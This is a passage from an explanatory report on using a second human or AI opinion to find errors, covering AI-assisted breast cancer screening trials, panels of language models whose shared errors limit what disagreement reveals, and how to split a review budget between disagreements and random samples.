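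This happened 1,345 times, for about one woman in eight. The readers called back 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer. Ordinary screening had found 106 cancers, so the extra review raised the total by 10.4%. It also increased the number of women called back by 11.3%.

Four of the 11 cancers had already been through ordinary arbitration. In these cases, one human reader may have raised a correct warning that the arbitrators dismissed, and the AI prompted another look. An extra review can therefore correct some wrong arbitration decisions as well as errors that both readers made.

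Readers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the cases, and found three of the 11 cancers among them. The most common reason for not calling a woman back, given in 54% of dismissals, was that there was no notable change from her earlier mammograms. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women sent back to routine screening had cancer, because three years of follow-up aren't available. The results of Warren and colleagues suggest that some of these women probably had cancer.

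A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. Every case that either radiologist or the AI flagged went to a consensus meeting. Adding the AI increased the number of cases discussed from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of cancers found from 105 to 115. That is about 86 extra cases for each extra cancer, compared with about 13 cases per cancer without the AI. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were all of a less aggressive type.

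An extra reader adds work, so the GEMINI researchers also simulated a way to offset that work. If the first reader and the AI both cleared a woman, nobody else would read her mammogram, but people would still review any case where the AI disagreed with the final decision. In the simulation, this would have found the same 11 extra cancers with 31% fewer human readings if one person did each extra review, or 19% fewer if three people did.

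### Fewer readings, more arbitration

Kelly and colleagues used records of 115,973 women from five NHS services to estimate the effect of using AI as the second reader on a larger scale. Including the cases the AI couldn't handle, initial readings fell by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943. Arbitrations rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. If an arbitration takes as long as five readings, total reader time would fall by 32%.

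In the simulation, cancer detection also rose by about 18%, from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women. That figure counts cancers that either reader flagged, before anyone arbitrated. When real arbitrators made the decisions in the study by Warren and colleagues, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Simulations can seriously overstate the benefits of reviewing disagreements if they assume that people will resolve them correctly.

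Differences between old and new data can also produce many more disagreements. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI on new mammograms at two services in 2023 and 2024, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had used mammograms from 2016 to set the threshold for flagging a woman. In the first weeks the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer X-ray machines were probably part of the reason. After the researchers raised the threshold, the AI still flagged 6.7% and 10%. A screening centre that started using the AI with the original threshold would have had far more cases to arbitrate than it had planned for.

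Even a large cut in reading time may free few radiologists for other work. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculated that reading screening mammograms takes up only 9% of radiologists' time at Norway's breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save half of that, or the work of about 3.3 full-time radiologists nationwide. If the share of women called back rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra tests would take the work of 4.6 full-time radiologists, which is more than the saving.

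### A risk score that decides how many people look

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this method or to ordinary double reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists also saw the areas the AI had marked.

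This form of targeted review reduced screen reading by 44%, which implies that only about 12% of the women had a second reader. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the number of cancers in each group:

| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
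| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women wrongly called back | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Because the upper end of that interval is below 20%, the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse.

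Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably wouldn't have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may mean fewer cancers at the next screening, but some might never have harmed the woman. Results from later screening rounds should show how many fall into each group.

The Swedish method may have worked well because radiologists saw the AI's marks while making their own decisions. In London, arbitrators received the AI's opinion as an objection to a colleague's decision and could dismiss it. But the trials used different AI systems in different countries, so they can't establish that this was the reason. The Swedish trial also changed both the number of readers and the information they saw, without measuring the effects separately.

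Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) reviewed 13 studies, most of them simulations, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. They also found that AI had more consistent advantages when it sorted cases than when it replaced a reader. They report that sorting reduced the number of women called back by 11% and initial readings by 44% to 70%, without a clear change in cancer detection. Replacing a reader also maintained detection, but its effect on call-backs varied, and some of the work moved to arbitration.

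Sorting by risk has a weakness that double reading avoids, because only one person will look at a mammogram with cancer if the AI gives it a low score. In the German study, which used the same algorithm as the Swedish trial, 13 of the 115 cancers had scores below 10, and radiologists found them because every image had two readers. Four of the 13 were triple-negative, an aggressive type. On average, a single radiologist in that study flagged only about three-quarters of all the cancers. In the Swedish trial, however, women in the AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43, compared with 59). If the single readers missed cancers of this kind, the method seems to have found enough others to make up for it.

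## Panels of language models: what disagreement reveals and what agreement hides

A second opinion from a language model usually costs very little, unlike one from a radiologist, so an organisation can have another model, or a whole panel, check every decision its first model makes. People then review only the cases on which the models disagree. This approach works well only if the models make different mistakes.

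### Confidence and disagreement

An organisation can get one kind of warning about errors from a single language model. The model writes in small units of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each one, so a person can check answers with low probabilities. But a model may also give a high probability to a wrong answer. If it learned the wrong date for an event, it may produce that date with 99% confidence, and a rule that refers only low-confidence answers to a person won't send it for review.

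Disagreement can catch such an error because it depends on a second answer. An organisation can get one by putting the same question to another model or a panel, or by giving a model two different records of the same event. It can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a job applicant's sex, and check whether the same model changes its answer.

Even equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, for instance because their training started from different random numbers. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use this disagreement to decide which cases to refer to an expert. Their method averages the predictions of a group of such models and measures how much the predictions move when it slightly changes the input. Each case gets a score, which is lower if the average is close to 50:50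 or the predictions move a lot, and cases below a threshold go to the expert. In experiments with language models, a group let through substantially fewer errors than a single model did and referred moderately more cases.

### A second model's surprise

The second model doesn't have to produce an answer of its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), it reads the question and the first model's answer, and the researchers calculate how probable it finds each token of that answer. They combine the probabilities into a score:

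surprise = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log pₜ )

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the probability that the second model assigns to token t. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 50% and 2%, the score is 1 / √(0.5 × 0.02) = 10. If both probabilities are 90%, the score is about 1.1.

Gorbett and Jana tested the score on questions with known answers, using seven small models with at most 8 billion parameters each. They used the AUROC to measure how well the score separated wrong answers from right ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

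| Test | First model's own uncertainty | Second model's surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Trivia without a source text (TriviaQA) | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the second model's surprise was a better signal than the first model's own uncertainty for 12 of the 15 pairs of models. Whether the second model was more accurate than the first made little difference there, but it did matter on trivia questions with a source text. In one pair, Qwen-7B checked answers from Mistral-7B, which was almost exactly as accurate. Qwen's surprise had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. The two models probably lacked the same knowledge, so Qwen's surprise was low even when Mistral was wrong.

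An organisation can also have the second model answer the question itself and compare the two answers. This takes more computation, but in mathematics it worked much better than the surprise score, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.62 for pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate. Asking the second model directly whether the first answer was correct gave only 0.60 in mathematics and was barely better than guessing on the other tests. All of these models are weak by current standards, so the figures may not apply to the models organisations use now.

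### Two accounts of the same event

NASA collects voluntary reports about problems in aviation. Most include both the reporter's own narrative and a short synopsis by an analyst. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) trained models on each type of account to predict whether the analyst had classified the main problem as one with the aircraft. The predictions from the two accounts differed in 11.3% of the test cases.

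The researchers then compared reviewing reports on which the predictions differed with reviewing the same number of reports on which the model was least confident. Reviewing the disagreements found more of the model's errors at every review size from 1% to 30% of the reports.

This comparison probably makes disagreement look more useful than it is. The analyst who wrote the synopsis also assigned the category that counted as the right answer, so a model reading the synopsis had indirect access to the analyst's opinion. The researchers also chose the cases so that exactly half were aircraft problems, which doesn't match the proportion in practice. They describe the result as exploratory and suggest using the method to check reports that analysts have already classified, since no synopsis exists before then.

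Even with this advantage, disagreement could expose only about half of the errors. Judging by the scores of the researchers' better models, predictions were wrong for roughly 12.5% of narratives and 11% of synopses. When a question has two possible answers, adding the two error rates counts each disagreement once and each shared error twice. Both predictions were therefore wrong on about (12.5% + 11% − 11.3%) / 2, or 6.1%, of reports.

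### The same model with altered details

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* describes an audit in which the second opinion comes from the same model that first scored the candidate. The audit changes the candidate's sex, race and age group to those of the more successful groups and has the model score the candidate again. Reviewers start with the decisions where the score changed most. Reviewing 5% of decisions in this order found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random 5%.

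The study counts candidates as harmed if the model rejected them but would have selected them with the altered details. The same test therefore produces the ranking and determines who counts as harmed. An auditor who has run it already knows both decisions for every candidate and could list the rejected candidates whose result changed. That list would contain all of the harmed candidates and only 0.9% of the decisions.

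The 55% measures how well the size of the change in score guides reviewers to harmed candidates. It guides them very well at first and then poorly, since finding 80% of the harmed candidates took reviews of 34% of all decisions. Someone who narrowly misses the threshold can lose a place because of a very small change in score, and those candidates come late in the queue. The 55% doesn't measure how well the audit would find discrimination that a court or an experienced recruiter had identified. The author also trained the model on US census records rather than records of real applicants, and treated an income above $50,000 as being selected.

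The audit also can't detect anything that affects both runs equally. The model used education and working hours, which differ between men and women in the data and which the audit left unchanged. Reversing every decision the audit flagged would have raised women's selection rate from 8% of men's to 45%, still well below the 80% that US guidance uses as a warning level. Comparing the two runs can't show how much of the remaining gap is unfair.

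### The shared-error formula

The number of errors that two systems share depends on how often each is wrong and on how much their errors overlap. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two error rates and ρ the correlation between their errors. A correlation of zero means that an error by one system doesn't make an error by the other any more likely. The share of cases that both get wrong is

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

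To see why, let each system's result be 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The product of the two results is 1 only if both systems are wrong, so its average is the share of cases that both get wrong. The covariance of the results is this average minus p₁p₂. The covariance also equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a result that can only be 0 or 1 is √(p(1 − p)). Setting the two expressions for the covariance equal gives the formula.

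Take again the system that makes a million yes/no decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. Suppose a second system checks them all, has an error rate of 3%, and makes errors that have a correlation of 0.3 with the first system's. Then

0.01 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.0995 × 0.1706 = 0.0003 + 0.0051 = 0.0054

The two systems are both wrong on about 5,400 cases, and because there are only two possible answers, they give the same wrong answer each time. They disagree on about 29,200 cases. The first system is wrong in 4,600 of these and the second in the other 24,600.

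| Second system's error rate | Correlation | Disagreements | First system's errors exposed | First system's errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 39,400 | 9,700 | 300 |
| 3% | 0.3 | 29,200 | 4,600 | 5,400 |
| 3% | 0.57 (the maximum) | 20,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 13,900 | 6,900 | 3,100 |

If the two systems' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the first system is wrong in about 16% of the disagreements, compared with 1% of a random sample. Reviewing disagreements is therefore an efficient way to find errors, but after people have reviewed all 29,200 of them, more than half of the first system's errors remain undetected.

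A correlation of 0.3 is more than half the maximum possible in this example, which is 0.57. The correlation can't go higher because the two systems can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. At the maximum, the second system makes all of the first one's errors plus 20,000 of its own, so every disagreement is a false alarm.

An organisation can't learn which row of the table it is in by reviewing only the disagreements. It would find 4,600 errors by the first system and 24,600 by the second whether the systems shared another 300 errors or 50,000. To find out, people have to check some of the cases on which the systems agree, such as a random sample.

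*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested how pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true or false, and counted the false claims that both models in a pair accepted. It took each model's judgement from its answer and also from a probe, a simple formula trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Disagreement between two probes exposed an average of 39% or 43% of the more accurate probe's errors, depending on the type of probe. These figures are close to the 46% in the running example.

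Using probes instead of the models' answers reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The share fell because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers (0.28 compared with 0.25).

### Nine judges and two votes

If judges make independent mistakes and are right more often than not, a majority of nine should be much more reliable than any one of them. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine language models from seven companies. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had also judged each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

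Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth, known as the effective number of votes, is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Averaging their votes reduces random variation only as much as averaging 2.2 independent ones. Five such judges would already be worth about two votes, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

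The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions about sentences, the best single model clearly beat the panel, although an organisation would need to know the right answers to identify that model. Giving more accurate models more weight made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46, so the panel was worth slightly fewer independent votes.

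Kohli's figures also show what reviewers would find if they looked only at disagreements:

| | Items | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine models gave the same answer | 319 | 290 | 29 |
| The models disagreed | 681 | 430 | 251 |
| Total | 1,000 | 720 | 280 |

If reviewers read every item on which the panel disagreed, they would catch 90% of the wrong majority answers, but they would have to read 68% of the items. The majority was wrong on 37% of those items, not much more than the 28% in a random sample. On questions this hard, a large panel disagrees so often that its disagreements do little to help reviewers choose which items to read.

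All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. On 29 of these items, the models all gave the same wrong answer. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong answers, so their disagreement would have sent the item to a reviewer even though no model was right. Models can disagree while all being wrong only when a question has more than two possible answers.

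Some items were ambiguous, and a model could be "wrong" by choosing a reasonable reading that most people hadn't chosen. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between four and six votes on these questions. The models in the panel, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best available, and newer ones may share more or fewer errors.

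### Pairing models from different families

Organisations can try to avoid shared errors by choosing models from different developers. In Kohli's panel this would have helped very little. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different developers averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel made up of the best model from each of the seven developers was worth only 1.9 votes.

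Gorbett and colleagues found a clearer reduction in correlation but almost no reduction in shared errors:

| | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both accept a false claim, same family | Both accept a false claim, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The formula explains why. The probes accepted about a fifth of the false claims, so even independent errors would often coincide. The p₁p₂ term accounted for about half of the shared errors, and a lower correlation reduces only the other half. Two of the five families also had only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in pairs from different families, which made those pairs look worse. When the researchers left them out, mixing families reduced shared errors by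 about one percentage point with the first type of probe and not at all with the second.

Mixing model families could be more valuable when systems are rarely wrong. When two systems have error rates of 1% and 3%, independent errors would almost never coincide, so correlation causes about 94% of the errors they share. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the number of hidden errors from about 6,400 to 4,700. However, these correlations come from models that were wrong much more often, and mixing may affect more accurate systems differently.

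Which two models are paired matters more than whether they come from the same family. Across pairs and datasets, the share of false claims that both probes accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Gorbett and colleagues therefore recommend measuring accuracy and shared errors on cases like those the organisation will face.

The best evidence for using a different model comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. One review by a fresh session of Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by fresh Claude sessions found 64. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair on the same material, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The mixed pair may therefore have beaten the two Claude reviews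 because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because it is a different model.

The mixed pair still missed 65 errors, compared with the roughly 54 expected if the two reviews had missed errors independently. Song's main comparison used one of the more favourable combinations of reviews. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and same-model pairs found 30% to 43%. The study is small, software matched the reviews to the planted errors, and Song could not check the records of the same-model reviews against their original output.

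### Errors on which every model agrees

Better models may disagree less often but still make some of the same errors. In *ReviewMap*, Na and Kim (2026) had panels of three models classify 470 comments from peer reviews of AI papers. The models decided whether each comment assessed the paper's claims and methods, judged its value, or did neither. Five people classified the same comments, and the researchers compared each panel's answer with the most common human answer.

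| Panel | Comments on which all three models agreed | Mismatches with people | Comments on which the models split | Mismatches with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three open-weight models | 401 | 17 | 69 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | 430 | 23 | 40 | 17 |

Reviewing disagreements worked well for the open-weight panel. Someone who read the 69 comments on which the models split would have found 30 of the 47 mismatches, whereas 69 random comments would have contained about seven. All three models agreed on the comments containing the other 17 mismatches.

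The stronger panel had fewer mismatches (40), but its models also split less often, and 23 of the 40 were on comments where they agreed. These numbers are small, but they fit a larger study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which Song cites. It found that the errors of larger, more accurate models were more strongly correlated. As models improve, they may make fewer errors, but disagreement may also expose a smaller share of them.

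Without human answers, nobody can tell how often models are wrong when they agree. In *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, Möller (2026) used fixed rules and language models to sort 56,198 web pages by how much they needed an expert's attention. Two models agreed on 75.8% of 182 flagged cases. Möller treats this figure as a measure of consistency only, because no expert had judged the cases.

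The sorting gave 37,983 pages a lower priority. When one model examined 300 of them more closely, it raised a possible problem on 100. No person had confirmed these problems, and Möller had deliberately included riskier pages in the 300, so the result doesn't show that a third of all the lower-priority pages have problems. But a low priority isn't proof that a page is correct, because the same kind of model can reverse that judgement on a second reading.

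### Checking opposite claims

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model, in separate questions, about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. Only one can be true, so if two models accept both claims, each must have accepted a false one. A benefits agency could similarly ask models whether a claimant meets a condition and, separately, whether the claimant fails to meet it.

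Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the check reveals the shared error. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the models don't both contradict themselves. For example, if both say that 61 is larger than 72 and not smaller, their answers are wrong but consistent. No analysis of those answers alone could reveal the mistake, because two models that correctly judged a different pair could show the same pattern.

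The check therefore gives only a minimum number of shared errors. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, while the check's minimum was 2% to 11%.

How many of the models' shared errors the check catches depends on how they tend to answer. Many of the models tended to answer "yes" to everything, so they often accepted both claims in a pair, and the check caught 71% to 98% of the shared errors. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, it caught 30% to 78%. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it caught 5% to 77%. A system trained to be consistent can still be wrong, but without the contradictions that the check relies on.

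The two claims must also contradict each other. "The applicant has lived in Britain" and "The applicant has lived abroad" can both be true, so two models that accept both may have made no mistake. The researchers could build the pairs for their experiment from existing datasets, but an organisation would have to write its own, or have a model write them and then check the wording.

The probes' confidence can help people find some of the remaining shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by the confidence of the less confident probe. Among the 10% with the lowest confidence, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. They also trained a detector on shared errors. With one type of probe, it ranked claims considerably better than confidence did, as long as the new claims resembled those in its training data. On unfamiliar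 datasets it was less reliable than confidence, and for some pairs of models it did worse than guessing. An organisation would therefore need to train the detector on shared errors from its own work, which are the errors it has most trouble finding.

### False alarms from a weaker second model

A cheap second model can create a lot of extra work for reviewers if it makes more errors. In the running example, suppose the second system were wrong 10% of the time instead of 3% and still shared 5,400 errors with the first. The number of disagreements would rise from 29,200 to 99,200, but they would expose the same 4,600 errors by the first system, fewer than one for every 20 disagreements. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may also start to dismiss correct warnings, as the arbitrators in breast screening sometimes did.

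In Song's experiment, using a different model to review the text was no advantage when that model was a weaker reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, found 20% of the planted errors on average, or 24% when it saw only the finished text and not the original request. A fresh session of the model that had written the text found 27%.

Different models also raise false alarms about things they don't know. Of the 1,995 findings by the Gemini and GPT reviewers that matched no planted error, Song attributed 187 to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a real tool or feature didn't exist, perhaps because it wasn't covered in the model's training data. Song sorted the findings by keyword and did not check the results by hand. Some of the other unmatched findings may have been real faults that nobody had planted.

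The surprise score that Gorbett and Jana tested can also raise a false alarm when the first model gives a correct answer in unusual words, because the second model may assign that wording a low probability. In all of their pairs, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so their results don't show whether a small, cheap model can check a stronger one, the arrangement that would save the most money.

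### Unclear rules and contradictory records

Models can also disagree because the rule they apply is unclear. The five people in the *ReviewMap* study followed the same written guideline, worked independently and still gave different answers on 118 of the 470 comments. In 102 of these, they differed only over whether the comment assessed the paper or judged its value. The guideline lists "The empirical gains are marginal" as a judgement of value, but a reader could reasonably take it as a comment on the results.

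The open-weight panel disagreed with the human majority on 47 comments, and the people had disagreed among themselves on 35 of those. Counting all 35 as errors assumes that the majority was right, even though it may have been only three people out of five.

The models disagreed more when the question was harder to define. On a larger set of comments, Na and Kim asked them whether each judgement of value rested on stated evidence. All three models agreed in only 38% of cases. Na and Kim ran each model three times, and each was more consistent with itself than with the others, which suggests that each applied its own standard of what counts as evidence. The guideline and the models' instructions also gave different descriptions of what counts as evidence, but Na and Kim did not test whether this caused any of the disagreement.

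An organisation can use the same comparison to decide how to handle a disagreement. If a model changes its answer when it runs again, the case may be close or the model unreliable, and a person can settle it. If each model gives the same answer every time but the models disagree with each other, the organisation should check whether the rule covers the case. Clarifying the rule could then settle hundreds of similar cases at once, whereas reviewers who decide them one by one may each interpret the rule differently.

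Sometimes the records conflict. In another part of their study, Ihshaish and colleagues trained a model to read technicians' reports on aircraft displays and predict which part the workshop had replaced. Engineers at GE Aerospace examined 168 cases in which the prediction didn't match the record of parts used. They attributed 35 of the mismatches to errors by the model. In another 126, the technician's report contradicted the parts record, and the other seven involved faults that didn't fit any category. The engineers could see the model's prediction while they judged each case, which may have made them more inclined to blame the records.

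## Dividing one review budget between disagreements and a random sample

An organisation can review disagreements to find errors and still measure how many errors remain. It separates the decisions on which its two systems disagree from those on which they agree, then reviews a random sample from each group. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The two samples can differ greatly in size, as long as the organisation weights the results.

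In the running example, the first system makes a million yes/no decisions and gets 10,000 wrong. The shared-error formula implies that the two systems disagree on 29,200 decisions and that the first system is wrong in 4,600 of them (15.8%). They agree on the other 970,800, of which the first system gets 5,400 wrong (0.56%). Reviewing a disagreement is therefore about 28 times as likely to reveal an error as reviewing an agreement. Suppose again that people have time for 10,000 reviews and recognise every error they see.

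### Three ways to spend 10,000 reviews

To estimate the overall error rate, the organisation multiplies the error rate in each sample by that group's share of all decisions and adds the two results. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the variance of such an estimate. Without a small adjustment for samples that cover much of a group, the standard error is

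SE = √( A² / n₁ + B² / n₂ )

where n₁ is the number of disagreements that people review and n₂ the number of agreements. A is the disagreements' share of all decisions multiplied by the standard deviation within that group, √(p(1 − p)). B is the same quantity for agreements:

A = 0.0292 × 0.364 = 0.0106

B = 0.9708 × 0.0744 = 0.0722

Moving one review from the agreements to the disagreements reduces A²/n₁ by about A²/n₁² and increases B²/n₂ by about B²/n₂². The standard error is smallest when these two changes are equal, which happens when n₁/n₂ = A/B. This rule, called Neyman allocation, gives disagreements 0.0106 / (0.0106 + 0.0722), or 12.8%, of the reviews.

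| Plan | Disagreements reviewed | Agreements reviewed | Errors found | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 290 | about 9,710 | 100 | 0.20 points |
| Neyman allocation | 1,280 | 8,720 | 250 | 0.16 points |
| Mostly disagreements | 8,000 | 2,000 | 1,270 | 0.32 points |

Neyman allocation makes a disagreement only about five times as likely to be reviewed as an agreement, although it is 28 times as likely to contain an error. This is because the rule depends on each group's standard deviation, which rises roughly with the square root of the error rate when errors are rare. The rule also accounts for how many agreements there are, since misjudging the error rate of the 970,800 agreements by a little matters more than misjudging that of the 29,200 disagreements by a lot.

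When people mostly review disagreements, they find about 1,260 errors there and only 11 among the agreements. Each of those 11 counts as 485 errors in the estimate, because people review one agreement in 485. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from finding so few errors among the agreements. If the organisation gave up the estimate and spent all 10,000 reviews on disagreements, it would find only about 300 more errors.

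An even split is a good compromise. With 5,000 reviews in each group, people would find about 815 errors, eight times as many as with the simple random sample, and the margin of error would be the same, at 0.20 points. An organisation that needs a certain precision can first work out how many agreements it has to review, then use the rest of its reviews for disagreements.

### Setting the split before the results are in

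The calculation uses error rates that the organisation doesn't know at the start but can estimate from a pilot, a small first round of reviews in both groups. *CleanScore* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI benchmarks, recommends setting this kind of allocation from pilot data and not changing it in response to the final results.

A pilot that reviews only 200 agreements has a 33% chance of finding no errors (0.9944²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33). The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, so Neyman allocation would give agreements no further reviews, and the organisation would never discover the 5,400 errors among them. Setting a minimum number of reviews for each group prevents this. Alternatively, the organisation can use the rule of three's upper limit on the error rate, which is 3/200 = 1.5% here and would give agreements about 92% of the reviews.

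Koomullil tested a more detailed two-phase design on the descriptions of university grants. A model learned from the first phase's labels which texts people should read in the second. With 100 labels across both phases, the typical error in the estimated research funding was 42% lower than when a text's chance of selection depended only on its dollar value. However, he simulated the review with labels that people had already produced. The improvement was 9% to 36% when he treated a single reader's labels or the majority's as correct, and it almost disappeared at one setting of the model.

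Other results suggest that allocation usually only moderately reduces the number of reviews needed for a given precision. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence and simulated checking 200 of them. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points when each group received reviews in proportion to its size, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. Giving every group the same number of reviews raised the error to 4.56, because many reviews went to confidence levels that contained few answers. In an example in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), sampling groups at different rates reduced human reviews by up to 12.9%. The reduction is larger in the running example, where Neyman allocation would match the simple random sample's precision with 31% fewer reviews. The main benefit of reviewing more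 disagreements is still that people find more errors.

### When some errors cost more

So far every error has counted equally. If the aim is to prevent harm, the value of a review is the chance that the decision is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer notices, times the harm that a correction would prevent. If reviewers are equally likely to notice either kind of error, a decision on which the systems agree is worth reviewing before one on which they disagree only if an error in it would do more than 28 times as much harm.

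Some decisions meet that test. Suppose the 20 decisions that wrongly stop somebody's only income are among 2,000 decisions to stop such an income. The organisation can make these 2,000 a third group and review them all. Reviewers would see all 20 errors, which a random sample of 10,000 would probably miss. If they split the other 8,000 reviews evenly between disagreements and agreements, they would find about 650 ordinary errors instead of 815, and the margin of error would rise from 0.20 to 0.23 points.

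If the organisation also wants to estimate the total harm from errors, such as the money it wrongly withheld, it would replace √(p(1 − p)) with the standard deviation of the amount in each group. Groups with a few very large possible errors would then receive more reviews. Koomullil did something similar, grouping texts by how the automated readers had labelled them, always including those with the most money, and sampling the rest of each group by dollar value.

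The best split also depends on review time. If a disagreement takes four times as long to review as an agreement, the ratio n₁/n₂ that gives the most precise estimate for the same working time is half what it would be if both took equally long. In general, the organisation should divide each group's A or B by the square root of that group's time per review.

### When reviewers miss errors

If reviewers catch half of the errors in both groups and raise no false alarms, the three plans find about 50, 125 and 635 errors. Doubling the estimated error rate corrects for the misses, but the margins of error become 0.28, 0.23 and 0.45 points, even if the organisation knows the catch rate exactly.

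False alarms require another correction. Let c be the catch rate and f the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly call errors. The apparent error rate is then cp + f(1 − p), where p is the true rate, so

p = (apparent rate − f) / (c − f)

Choi and colleagues use an equivalent formula to correct the verdicts of a language model that judges another model's answers. The formula can also correct people's verdicts. If reviewers had the same rates as the experts who checked assessments of teaching videos (c = 44% and f = 10%), a simple random sample from the running example would have an apparent error rate of 10.34%, and the formula would give the true rate, (10.34 − 10) / (44 − 10) = 1%.

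This correction would be of little use. Dividing by c − f, or 0.34, almost triples the margin of error, which would be about 1.8 points for a true rate of 1%. A small mistake in f would distort the estimate even more. If f was 10% but the organisation thought it was 9%, it would estimate an error rate of 3.8% instead of 1%. Checking the flagged decisions a second time is more reliable.

Catch rates may also differ between the groups if reviewers know which cases are disagreements. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the errors in disagreements but 40% of those in agreements. The organisation would conclude that 63% of errors were in disagreements, when the true share is 46%. It can detect the difference in catch rates by planting errors in both groups. The errors planted in agreements should resemble mistakes that both systems make, which people may also find harder to notice.

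### Active sampling

An organisation can give each case its own probability of review instead of dividing its decisions into groups. In active sampling, this probability rises with a model's uncertainty about the case. The optimize-and-estimate method for tax audits is similar, but uses predicted revenue in place of uncertainty.

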